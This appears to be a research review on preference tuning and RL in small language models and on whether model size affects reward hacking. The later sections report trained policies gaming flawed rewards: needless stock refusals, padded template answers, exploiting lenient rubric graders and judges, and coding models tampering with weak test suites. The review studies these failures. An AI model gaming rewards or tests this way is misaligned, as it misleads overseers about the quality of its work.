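*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) reports training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, separately with DPO and seven related losses. GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 32.9% of the comparisons. DPO raised this to 34.4% and the best loss to 36.0%, while two losses lowered it to about 31%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so even the best of the eight results could be due to chance. After a correction for answer length, DPO's win rate was lower than the starting model's (15.0% against 16.4%), and only the best loss beat the starting model, at 17.1%.

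The best loss stops training on an output once its probability has moved by a set margin. Yao and colleagues found that their model rarely reached this margin. Their choice of β explains this at least as well as a lack of capacity, which was their explanation. With their β of 0.1, an output's log-probability had to change by at least 10 nats to reach the margin. When they raised β to 1 or more, which makes the margin smaller, so many outputs passed it within a few iterations that learning stalled.

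Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used a still smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. One task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. SFT reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO alone reached 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. The 0.18-point gain over SFT is weak evidence that adding DPO helped, because they ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report accuracy.

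This task also can't reveal much about preference optimization, because here DPO is nearly the same thing as SFT. The model chooses between two labels, and Feng and Yang's loss leaves out the reference policy. If the correct label has probability p, the other has 1 − p, and the loss with β = 1 is

−log σ( log p − log(1 − p) ) = −log p,

which is exactly the SFT loss. Their β of 0.2 only changes how strongly the loss weights easy and hard questions.

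Feng and Yang also tested DPO on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as preferred and the model's own as rejected. DPO raised the overlap with Shakespeare's text by 0.19 points with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from unseen sonnets, but the score also varied by about 0.28 across repeated samples from the SFT model alone. A third set had 325 pairs but only 65 distinct prompts, and training on it never improved on the starting model. Feng and Yang suggest that preference tuning becomes effective only with enough model capacity and data. Their experiments varied the data but not the size of the model, and a few hundred pairs is very little for a model of any size.

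### One 1.7B model and five preference datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives scores for the publicly released model SmolLM2-1.7B after SFT and after DPO on different datasets. The averages in the table cover nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense.

| DPO data | Average of nine tests | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 40.9 |
| TuluDPO | 42.8 | 49.5 | 45.7 |
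| HelpSteer | 41.3 | 48.5 | 41.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 41.3 | 48.7 | 39.2 |
| CodePref | 40.0 | 47.5 | 44.4 |
| UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 44.3 | 49.9 | 50.2 |

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on CodePref lowered eight of its nine scores, an alignment tax, but training it on UltraMix raised all nine. Anthropic's 2022 assistants had shown such an alignment bonus only at 13 billion parameters and above, but a much smaller model can evidently get one too. The researchers curated UltraMix themselves, so its lead over the other datasets may be smaller elsewhere. TuluDPO, which they did not design, also produced a modest gain.

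### Eight algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 training algorithms in one code base and compares eight of them on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the training data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of solutions that the models had generated. The table gives accuracy on unseen GSM8K problems for four of the algorithms.

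| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| A version of GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

DPO added 14 points at 0.5B and 18 at 1.5B, compared with 8 at 7B, so a model doesn't need several billion parameters to benefit on this task. The larger gains don't show that small models learn better from preferences, because the 7B model had fewer problems left to get right. The 1.5B model also kept its general ability, with its average on three tests of science and everyday reasoning staying within 0.3 points of the starting score under all six methods that Li checked.

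The ranking of the algorithms changed with size. At the three smaller sizes, SimPO was the worst of the methods trained on fixed data, but it was the best of them at 7B. SFT led those methods at 1.5B and 3B but came last at 7B. The GRPO variant was slightly behind the best methods at 0.5B and ranked first at 1.5B. Li concludes that scale drives these reversals and that results from models of 3B or less do not predict which algorithm will work best at 7B.

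However, much of the reversal at 7B comes from answer format. Li's main measure counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. On a more flexible measure, which accepts the answer anywhere in the text, SimPO's score at 7B falls 4.9 points to about 80.9% and SFT's rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so a gap of more than 9 points almost disappears. Format also explains the strange results at 3B, where the untrained model scored 10.7% on the strict measure and 62.9% on the flexible one. At 1.5B the two measures differed by less than 1.4 points, so DPO's gain there was mostly real.

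SimPO's settings may have hurt its results at the smaller sizes. Li set the target margin γ to 0.5 and β to 0.1, which gives a target gap of γ/β = 5 nats per token between the two outputs. At that gap, each token of the preferred output would be about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the other. Li also trained and tested the models differently. Li used LoRA for the 7B model and full fine-tuning for most of the smaller ones. LoRA made little difference at 3B, but Li didn't compare the two methods at 7B. The test prompts included eight solved examples for the 1.5B and 7B models but none for the 0.5B model.

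In the study, two small models did poorly with CISPO, another GRPO variant, because of the algorithm rather than a lack of capacity. The 0.5B model ended with an accuracy of 0.15% and the 1.5B model with 5.2%. With the version in the table, the same two models reached 32.5% and 58.0%.

### GRPO on three models and three subjects

When a program can check the answers, training doesn't need a learned reward model, which removes one of the usual explanations for a small model's failure. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science questions and programming, then tested them on other benchmarks in the same subject. They used LoRA, two group sizes and two random seeds.

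GRPO raised the score in 58 of 72 comparisons in mathematics, but in only 28 of 72 for multiple-choice questions and 17 of 36 for programming. These counts combine many measurements of the same few trained models. The 36 programming comparisons, for example, come from three models, each trained with two group sizes and scored on three benchmarks in two ways. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, before and after training with the larger group size.

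| Model | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.5 → 36.5 | 70.8 → 75.7 | 4.3 → 6.2 |
| 4B | 9.1 → 20.3 | 11.6 → 13.3 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| 7B | 25.6 → 30.8 | 15.0 → 16.1 | 0.8 → 2.6 |

The smallest model improved on all three programming benchmarks, while the 4B model generally got worse. With the smaller group size, the 4B model fell from 8.8% to 6.3% on APPS, a set of programming exercises, and from 3.3% to 2.3% on Codeforces. Both are relative losses of about 30%, but the Codeforces drop is only two problems.

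Ghosh and colleagues then reversed most of the losses without enlarging the model. Training only the first two and last two layers raised the APPS score to 10.1%, above its starting point. When they also doubled the weight of correctness in the reward and trained only some of the attention matrices, it reached 11.8%. The Codeforces score recovered to 3.0%, still slightly below where it began. The researchers chose these changes after seeing where training had gone wrong, so the final scores may be somewhat too high, but the same 4B model still went from losing 29% of its starting APPS score to gaining 35%.

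Parameter count also did not reliably predict how well these models performed at the start. The 1.5B model had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and solved 71% of MATH-500 before GRPO. The 4B and 7B models solved 12% and 15%. On the harder problems of the 2026 AIME, a math competition, the 1.5B model's score rose from 1.3% to 6.2%. The two larger models started at zero and stayed at or near it, presumably because they produced almost no correct solutions for GRPO to reinforce.

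GRPO can also reduce the variety in a model's answers, which later training would need. On science questions from MMLU, the 7B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 40.1% to 41.6%, but the share of questions it got right at least once in five attempts fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

### A web agent that did not improve

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a more thorough negative result. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to click, type and navigate in MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks. The reward was 1 if the model completed the task and 0 otherwise. They scored each policy on 11 tasks, with five variations of each, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

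None of the 18 GRPO runs credibly improved on the supervised 4B model. The table gives representative results for the version that reads the page as text.

| Learning rate | KL coefficient β | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | – | 49.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 52.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 49.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 33.3% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 49.1% |

The small gain at the lowest rate disappeared when Gan and colleagues repeated the run with six training seeds. Success ranged from 45.5% to 52.7% and averaged 49.7%. Higher rates made the model worse. At the highest rate, 98% of the episodes ended in invalid output, and the researchers found almost no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward.

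A KL penalty prevented this collapse. With β = 0.05 at the highest learning rate, the policy had the same result as the supervised model on all 55 episodes, so it didn't improve either. Gradually lowering the learning rate also helped the policy recover at moderate rates, but again without a gain. Larger groups made high learning rates more harmful.

Doubling the model's size from 4B to 8B didn't help. Like the 4B model, the 8B model showed no credible improvement on text pages, and its success rate fell to zero at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With screenshots instead of text, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the 4B model's success rate went from 63.6% to 70.9%, which is within the margin of error, and the 8B model's fell from 63.6% to 45.5%.

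### Comparing sampled and greedy success

To check that their training code could work at all, Gan and colleagues looked for tasks with headroom. They defined it as

headroom = success rate when sampling − success rate with greedy decoding.

On the original 11 tasks, the supervised model succeeded 49% of the time with greedy decoding and 32% to 38% of the time with sampling. The researchers then measured both rates on all 119 MiniWoB tasks and picked ten where sampling did better. On one of these, drawing a line, greedy decoding never succeeded, while sampling succeeded 58% of the time.

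In the best of six runs on these ten tasks, the same recipe raised the 4B model's success rate with greedy decoding from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points (95% interval 8 to 40). Five of the runs gained between 12 and 22 points. The sixth used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and lost 6 points, although another seed at that rate gained 18.

The comparison predicts greedy scores because greedy decoding always picks the most probable button. If a policy chooses the right button 40% of the time and one wrong button 60% of the time, greedy decoding always fails, but it always succeeds if training raises the right button to 55%. Training could also raise the right button from 60% to 95% without changing the greedy score. Sampled behavior on the original tasks may therefore have improved somewhat even though greedy scores did not, but the researchers did not report sampled results for the trained policies.

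This definition of headroom is narrower than the usual one, which is that the starting policy sometimes produces better outputs. A policy that succeeds in 35% of its samples still gives GRPO both successes and failures to learn from. An average over tasks can also hide individual tasks where sampling does better. Gan and colleagues selected the ten tasks partly for low greedy success, so if they used the same episodes for selection and evaluation, some of the 22-point gain could be a return to a more typical score. The test takes little enough compute to be worth running before training, but two groups of tasks can't establish that zero is the right cutoff.

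### What predicts a gain better than size

How well a model already does on a task explains more of these results than its parameter count does. The 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models gained more from DPO on GSM8K than the 7B model, which already solved three quarters of the problems. On AIME, the 1.5B model occasionally solved a problem and improved, while larger models that never solved one had no correct solutions to learn from. A model may gain little because it is too weak for a task or because it is already good at it, so the gain needn't rise or fall steadily with size.

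The learning rate predicts harm better than it predicts benefit. Gan and colleagues' 4B agent succeeded 53% of the time at one rate and never at another, but no rate produced a credible gain on the tasks without headroom. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that, without pretraining text mixed in, every PPO run at 1.3 or 6 billion parameters diverged when the rate was above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering the rate also kept the 1B Pythia summarizer from failing in runs without a KL penalty.

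A model can therefore seem too small when only its settings are wrong. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes tuning the preference stage separately for models with 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which guards against this mistake. Li used the same learning rate at every size, which keeps the comparison simple but may favor whichever size that rate suits.

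Capacity itself may still matter in very small models. The two GPT-2 experiments can't show whether it does, because one used a loss almost identical to SFT's and the other had at most 325 preference pairs. A fair test of a model with fewer than half a billion parameters would need a task that the model sometimes gets right, thousands of varied preference pairs and a learning rate tuned for the model's size.

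## Flawed automatic rewards from 2B to 32B: scale reduced hacking in one study and left it unchanged in another

Developers often replace a learned reward model with something easier to build, such as a fixed scoring rule or a checklist that another language model marks. Two studies from 2026 tested whether larger policies, up to 32 billion parameters, exploit the flaws in such rewards less. In one study, on questions about images, hacking fell by more than half as the policy grew. In the other, on medical questions, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader to about the same extent.

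### A reward that checks only whether to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt combined an image with a question, and the models were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied GRPO with 649 prompts, 234 of them risky, and set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 at every size.

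Their form-only reward checks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with a label that marks the prompt as risky or harmless. It does not evaluate the content of the answer.

| Prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for any other output |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |

This reward favors refusal when the policy is unsure. If a prompt is risky with probability p, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. Since 36% of the training prompts were risky, a policy that couldn't tell risky prompts from harmless ones would do slightly better by refusing everything. A larger model that recognizes risky requests more reliably has less reason to refuse harmless ones, which may be part of why size helped in this study.

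The reward also gives the same 1.5 to a good answer and to a few irrelevant words. It then subtracts 0.01 per word, so a ten-word reply to a harmless question earns 0.9 more than a hundred-word one.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the choice between answering and refusing, and adds a term for overlap with a reference response. This term adds 3√c, where c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, so an output with a quarter of the words gains 1.5 and one with all of them gains 3. A stock refusal to a harmless question no longer scores well under this reward, though word overlap is still a crude measure of correctness.

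### Counting hacks and newly rewarded failures

A model with 235 billion parameters judged the trained policies' outputs on 320 new prompts. For each prompt, Yao and colleagues gave it the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response. They told it to label an output as hacking if the output refused needlessly, gave a generic or irrelevant answer, or gave a stock refusal. Correct refusals of risky requests did not count. The hacking rate is the share of outputs with this label.

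A second measure, the newly rewarded failure rate, covers only the prompts on which training raised the reward:

P( hacking | r(trained output) > r(SFT output) ).

Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are hacks, and 50 of the 100 earn more reward than the SFT model's outputs did. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, above the overall hacking rate of 40%, so hacks are overrepresented among the outputs that training made more rewarding. Hacks were overrepresented in this way for the 2B and 32B policies under both rewards.

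Yao and colleagues conclude that training created failures. The measure alone can't establish this, because the SFT model's output on the same prompt might also have been a hack. A weak model can give an irrelevant answer without any reinforcement learning. A side-by-side comparison, in which the judge scored outputs from before and after GRPO from 0 to 10, provides more direct evidence.

### What size improved and what the better reward improved

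The table gives the hacking rates under both rewards, and the side-by-side results under the answer-aware one.

| Measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, form-only reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Outputs worse than before, answer-aware reward | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |
| Average change in quality, answer-aware reward | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |

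Under the form-only reward, most of the improvement came between 2B and 8B. The difference between 8B and 32B is about three prompts out of 320. Even at 32B, 54.9% of the outputs were worse than before GRPO, three times as many as the judge labeled as hacks. Many outputs must therefore have lost quality in ways the hacking label did not cover. The penalty on words may have contributed, since it gave shorter answers higher rewards.

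Increasing the policy from 2B to 32B reduced hacking by 24 points, while switching the 2B policy to the answer-aware reward reduced it by 17. A 4B policy with the answer-aware reward hacked about as often as a 32B policy with the form-only reward. Switching rewards improved average quality more than increasing the policy's size did. Under the form-only reward, quality fell by 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 at 32B. Under the answer-aware reward, it rose at every size, including by 0.21 points at 2B.

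Combining the largest policy with the better reward gave the lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, but over a quarter of that policy's outputs still got worse. The average gain in quality also didn't grow steadily with size, as the 8B policy hardly improved.

Besides being smaller, the 2B model was the only one that the researchers fine-tuned with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have given it a worse starting point. They also used the same β for every model and did not compare the policies at equal KL distances, so the larger ones may have hacked less partly because training changed them less.

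Adding harder, ambiguous requests to both training and testing increased hacking at every size. Under the form-only reward, the 2B policy's rate rose to 48.1%. For these requests, this reward was 2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, although the reference response was an answer with a brief safety note. The answer-aware reward was slightly higher for answering, but hacking under it rose by 3 to 5 points at all four sizes.

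A third reward also gave policies credit for naming objects in the image. It raised the hacking rate by 2 to 3 points at every size compared with the answer-aware reward, perhaps because a policy can list objects without using them in its answer. In a separate task about charts, having a large model check whether the output's claims matched the image lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the checking method may not fully explain why hacking rose in one and fell in the other.

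### One phrase worth five points

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 for any other output containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Outputs over 15 words lost extra points. This reward ignores both the image and the risk label, so the policy that maximizes it gives every user the same refusal. A larger policy can't score higher by becoming more helpful, so if it hacks less, it has optimized the reward less completely.

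The researchers trained policies with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and can set separate limits on how far one update raises or lowers a token's probability. The hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. It fell sharply only with DAPO, from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

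A policy that used the phrase on every prompt would still have a hacking rate below 100%, because refusing risky prompts is correct. RLOO's nearly constant rate may therefore mean that its policies used the phrase on almost every prompt at all three sizes. On harmless prompts, 79.5% of the 2B policy's outputs and 86.1% of the 8B policy's were worse than before.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to the fact that it divides by the spread of rewards, which weakens extreme ones. If one output in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 with RLOO and about 2.6 with GRPO. Optimizers that rescale their updates would offset part of this difference. At 2B, GRPO also raised the reward more slowly than the other two algorithms, so its policies may have been at an earlier stage of the same collapse when training ended.

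They suggest that DAPO improved with size because small models lack the capacity to keep their outputs varied under its clipping. This is an interpretation, since they did not vary capacity separately from the other things that change with model size. GRPO and RLOO showed no similar improvement, so greater capacity does not seem to protect a policy in general. They also list only one clipping limit for DAPO, 0.2, which makes it unclear whether the upper and lower limits differed. With one result for each algorithm and size, chance variation between runs could also explain some of the pattern.

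### A checklist with a lenient grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to compute the reward. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", for a particular prompt. A grader model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, graded the answers. When tested on the untrained 7B model's answers, it disagreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 17% of criteria, usually by giving credit that the majority did not.

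Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three judges rejected. If the grader newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges rejected the same 39, the rate would be 39%. Requiring unanimity makes this a conservative estimate.

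The rate for the 7B policy rose from 39% to 65% during training. The 14B and 32B policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All three ended with similar rewards from the grader, but the larger policies earned higher rewards from the judges.

So size did help by another measure. If two policies get the same reward from the grader but one gets a higher reward from the judges, the grader overrates that one less. The exploitation rate doesn't capture this because it counts only newly credited criteria, not everything the policy already does well.

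The comparison has only one run per size, all on medical questions. The 32B run was the shortest, at 400 steps, compared with 475 for the 7B run. The judges' rewards peaked around step 250 for the 7B policy and step 200 for the 14B policy. The 32B policy's rewards were highest at its last checkpoint, so it may still have been improving when its run ended.

A better grader made a much larger difference. When the researchers trained the 7B policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, which agreed with the judges on 92% of criteria, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise.

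Even an accurate grader could not make up for a poor rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three judges preferred the trained 7B policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained answers were more complete but also less accurate and nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content.

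### Smaller policies under the same grader

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study, extends the range down to 1.7 billion parameters. It trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then tested them on benchmarks not used in training. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided the gold score. The table shows the share of criteria that only the weak grader credited, averaged over steps 400 to 600. It also compares the highest gold score with the average over those later steps.

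| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: falsely credited criteria | 57.6% | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| Medical: gold score, peak → later | 19.8 → 16.3 | 27.9 → 23.2 | 31.2 → 28.2 |
| Science: falsely credited criteria | 48.3% | 46.7% | 37.3% |
| Science: gold score, peak → later | 50.3 → 34.4 | 63.2 → 41.6 | 67.5 → 50.4 |

Larger policies had fewer falsely credited criteria, partly because their answers were better to begin with. The fall in the gold score after its peak did not shrink steadily with size. It was 3.5, 4.7 and 3.0 points on the medical questions and about 16, 22 and 17 on the science questions. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger policies started out better but were not clearly more resistant to overoptimization.

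Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, went smaller still and varied the policy and the judge separately. Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, and the reward was a judge's confidence that the answer was correct. The judge did not see the right answer. Wang measured how far the judge had been fooled by

h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts late in training and F₀ is the share it accepted at the start. For example, the 7B judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 47% later, so h is about 0.37. An h of 1 would mean that the judge accepted every wrong answer.

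| Judge | h, 0.5B policy | h, 1.5B policy | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 33% → 9% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 33% → 11% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 33% → 25% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 33% → 33% | 61% → 61% |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the size of the policy. Tripling the policy's size clearly reduced h with only one of the four judges. But with the two weakest judges, the smaller policy lost about two thirds or more of its accuracy, while the larger one lost less than a third. A KL penalty might have limited the damage, but the runs didn't use one.

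### Crude templates and small errors

The image and rubric studies probably reached different results partly because their rewards had different flaws. The form-only reward favored needless refusals and empty answers, which are much worse than what a capable model would normally write. A policy that can tell harmless requests from risky ones gets more reward by answering the harmless ones, so larger models, which are better at telling them apart, have less incentive to refuse.

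The rubric grader instead made many small mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified all the false credits in their four main 7B runs, over 53,000 of them. They found that 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that left a required point unstated, and 29% to answers that matched the topic but not the specific claim. For instance, an answer that lists a drug's side effects might get credit for a criterion that also requires the answer to say when to call a doctor. The proportions barely changed during training or with the stronger grader. Both good and bad policies often write such answers, so a larger policy can improve its answers and still get undeserved credit.

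As in the earlier glitch example, size should help only if larger policies initially produce the flawed output less often. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified policy, that wrong rewards for sufficiently rare outputs have little effect over a limited period of training, even when the calculation includes every possible output instead of a sample. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) experimented with a 1.5B policy and multiplied how often it produced each of 14 meaningless responses by how often the judge accepted that response. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the response with the highest product.

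Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same series of models on both kinds of flaw, and the two kinds can overlap. Late in training, Yang and colleagues' 8B policy filled its science answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists until they reached the length limit. So a rubric that is vulnerable to many small errors can also lead to a crude template.

The two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest. In the image study, hacking under the form-only reward hardly changed between 8B and 32B, which is close to the range that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. Most of the decrease came at smaller sizes, where Yang and colleagues also found fewer false credits as policies grew. The measures differ too much to identify a common size at which hacking levels off, but neither study found that growing beyond about 8 billion parameters helped much.

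A more capable policy could exploit some flaws more readily. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases to a judge and trained a 4B policy against it. The policy exploited a bias toward a strict output format much more slowly than biases toward certain words or self-praise. Before this training, the model followed that format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other patterns. A larger model would probably produce the format more reliably, so it might exploit the bias sooner.

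## Exploits that small models did not find: simulated control tasks and coding

Larger policies can hack more than small ones when an exploit takes skill, although with crude automatic rewards they hacked less or about as much. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that larger networks in simulated control tasks often earned more proxy reward but less gold reward. A 2026 coding experiment found final hack rates of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 65% for one with 14 billion. But other coding experiments produced hacking in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so these results don't establish a general size at which hacking begins.

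### Small networks in four simulations

Pan and colleagues' policies were small neural networks rather than language models, each trained from random weights to control cars, set epidemic restrictions, give insulin or play a video game. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of capacity better than most experiments with language models, where a larger policy usually also has a better starting point from pretraining. The networks also had no pretrained reference policy that a KL penalty could keep them close to.

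The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some had the right goals but the wrong weights, like a traffic reward that gave too little weight to sharp acceleration. Others used a different quantity to measure the goal, or measured it in only part of the simulation. For each proxy, the researchers trained networks of many widths and depths. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. The critic was always the same size as the policy.

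In one traffic task, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. The policy sets the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The gold reward favors short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller policies had their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

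Suppose one controlled car tries to join 19 others. If it merges, all 20 might travel at 20 meters per second. If it stops, it never arrives, but the other 19 might travel at 22, which raises the average speed to 20.9 and increases the proxy reward.

Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. At a critical network size, the proxy reward rose rapidly and the gold reward dropped. They labeled 23 merging policies of various sizes by gold reward and judged seven problematic. Their example of an acceptable policy had a single hidden layer of four units. For two other flawed rewards on the same road, the acceptable examples had two layers of 16 units and two layers of 96. The size at which a policy becomes problematic may therefore depend on the flaw in the reward.

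The table counts the proxies for which larger networks earned less gold reward, and those for which the drop was sudden.

| Environment | Proxies tested | Gold reward fell with size | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In two of these cases, it is debatable whether the larger policies did anything wrong. In the epidemic simulation, they imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The gold reward was lower because it also included the political cost of acting before many people were visibly ill. In the glucose simulation, larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the gold reward was based on cost. At the researchers' prices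 of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger policies' treatment still cost more overall, but some patients would prefer it.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the gold reward was the ordinary game score. Greater skill helped on both measures. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score.

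### More capable policies of the same size

Pan and colleagues also made policies more capable in ways other than enlarging the network. In a traffic task, they kept network size fixed and rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a set step. With finer steps, the policy earned about the same proxy reward but less gold reward. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the policy better information and slightly lowered the gold reward.

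When a Riverraid policy was trained for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, its gold reward first rose and then fell, even though larger networks had not done worse with this kind of proxy. A small policy that has not yet found an exploit might therefore find it with more training.

The merging task was also the only environment tested in which the proxy and gold rewards were negatively correlated. In most of the others, the two rewards were positively correlated even when the policy hacked, so a developer could not have ruled out hacking by checking that they agreed on ordinary behavior.

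The change was hard to detect without measuring the gold reward. Pan and colleagues tried comparing each policy's actions with those of the acceptable small policy. On the merging task, three versions of this test ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The last version reached 88% on the epidemic task, but every version did poorly on at least one task.

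### Coding models and an incomplete test suite

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar increase with size in language models. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models on 3,200 competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. The suite also had three weaknesses that let a program interfere with the tests instead of solving the problem. The prompt contained only the problem, so a model had to discover these weaknesses through training.

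A complete test suite provided the gold reward. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it earned at least 80% of the proxy reward and less than 10% of the gold reward.

They also checked whether each model could explain how the hacks worked. They showed it a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete suite but failed the complete one, and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers. The last column of the table gives the share of programs for which all three answers got high grades.

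| Model | Final hack rate | Explained the hack well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. They list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained but report no hack rate for it. The reported hack rates therefore stop at 14 billion parameters, and a larger model could have hacked more often or solved more problems honestly.

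The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models may also differ in their earlier training. The researchers describe the models in the size comparison as instruction-tuned, but the 7-billion-parameter model's 62% matches the figure they give elsewhere for the version without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version reached 74%. If the table mixes tuned and untuned models, instruction tuning could explain much of the difference between 62% and 78%. It is less likely to explain the much larger gap between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

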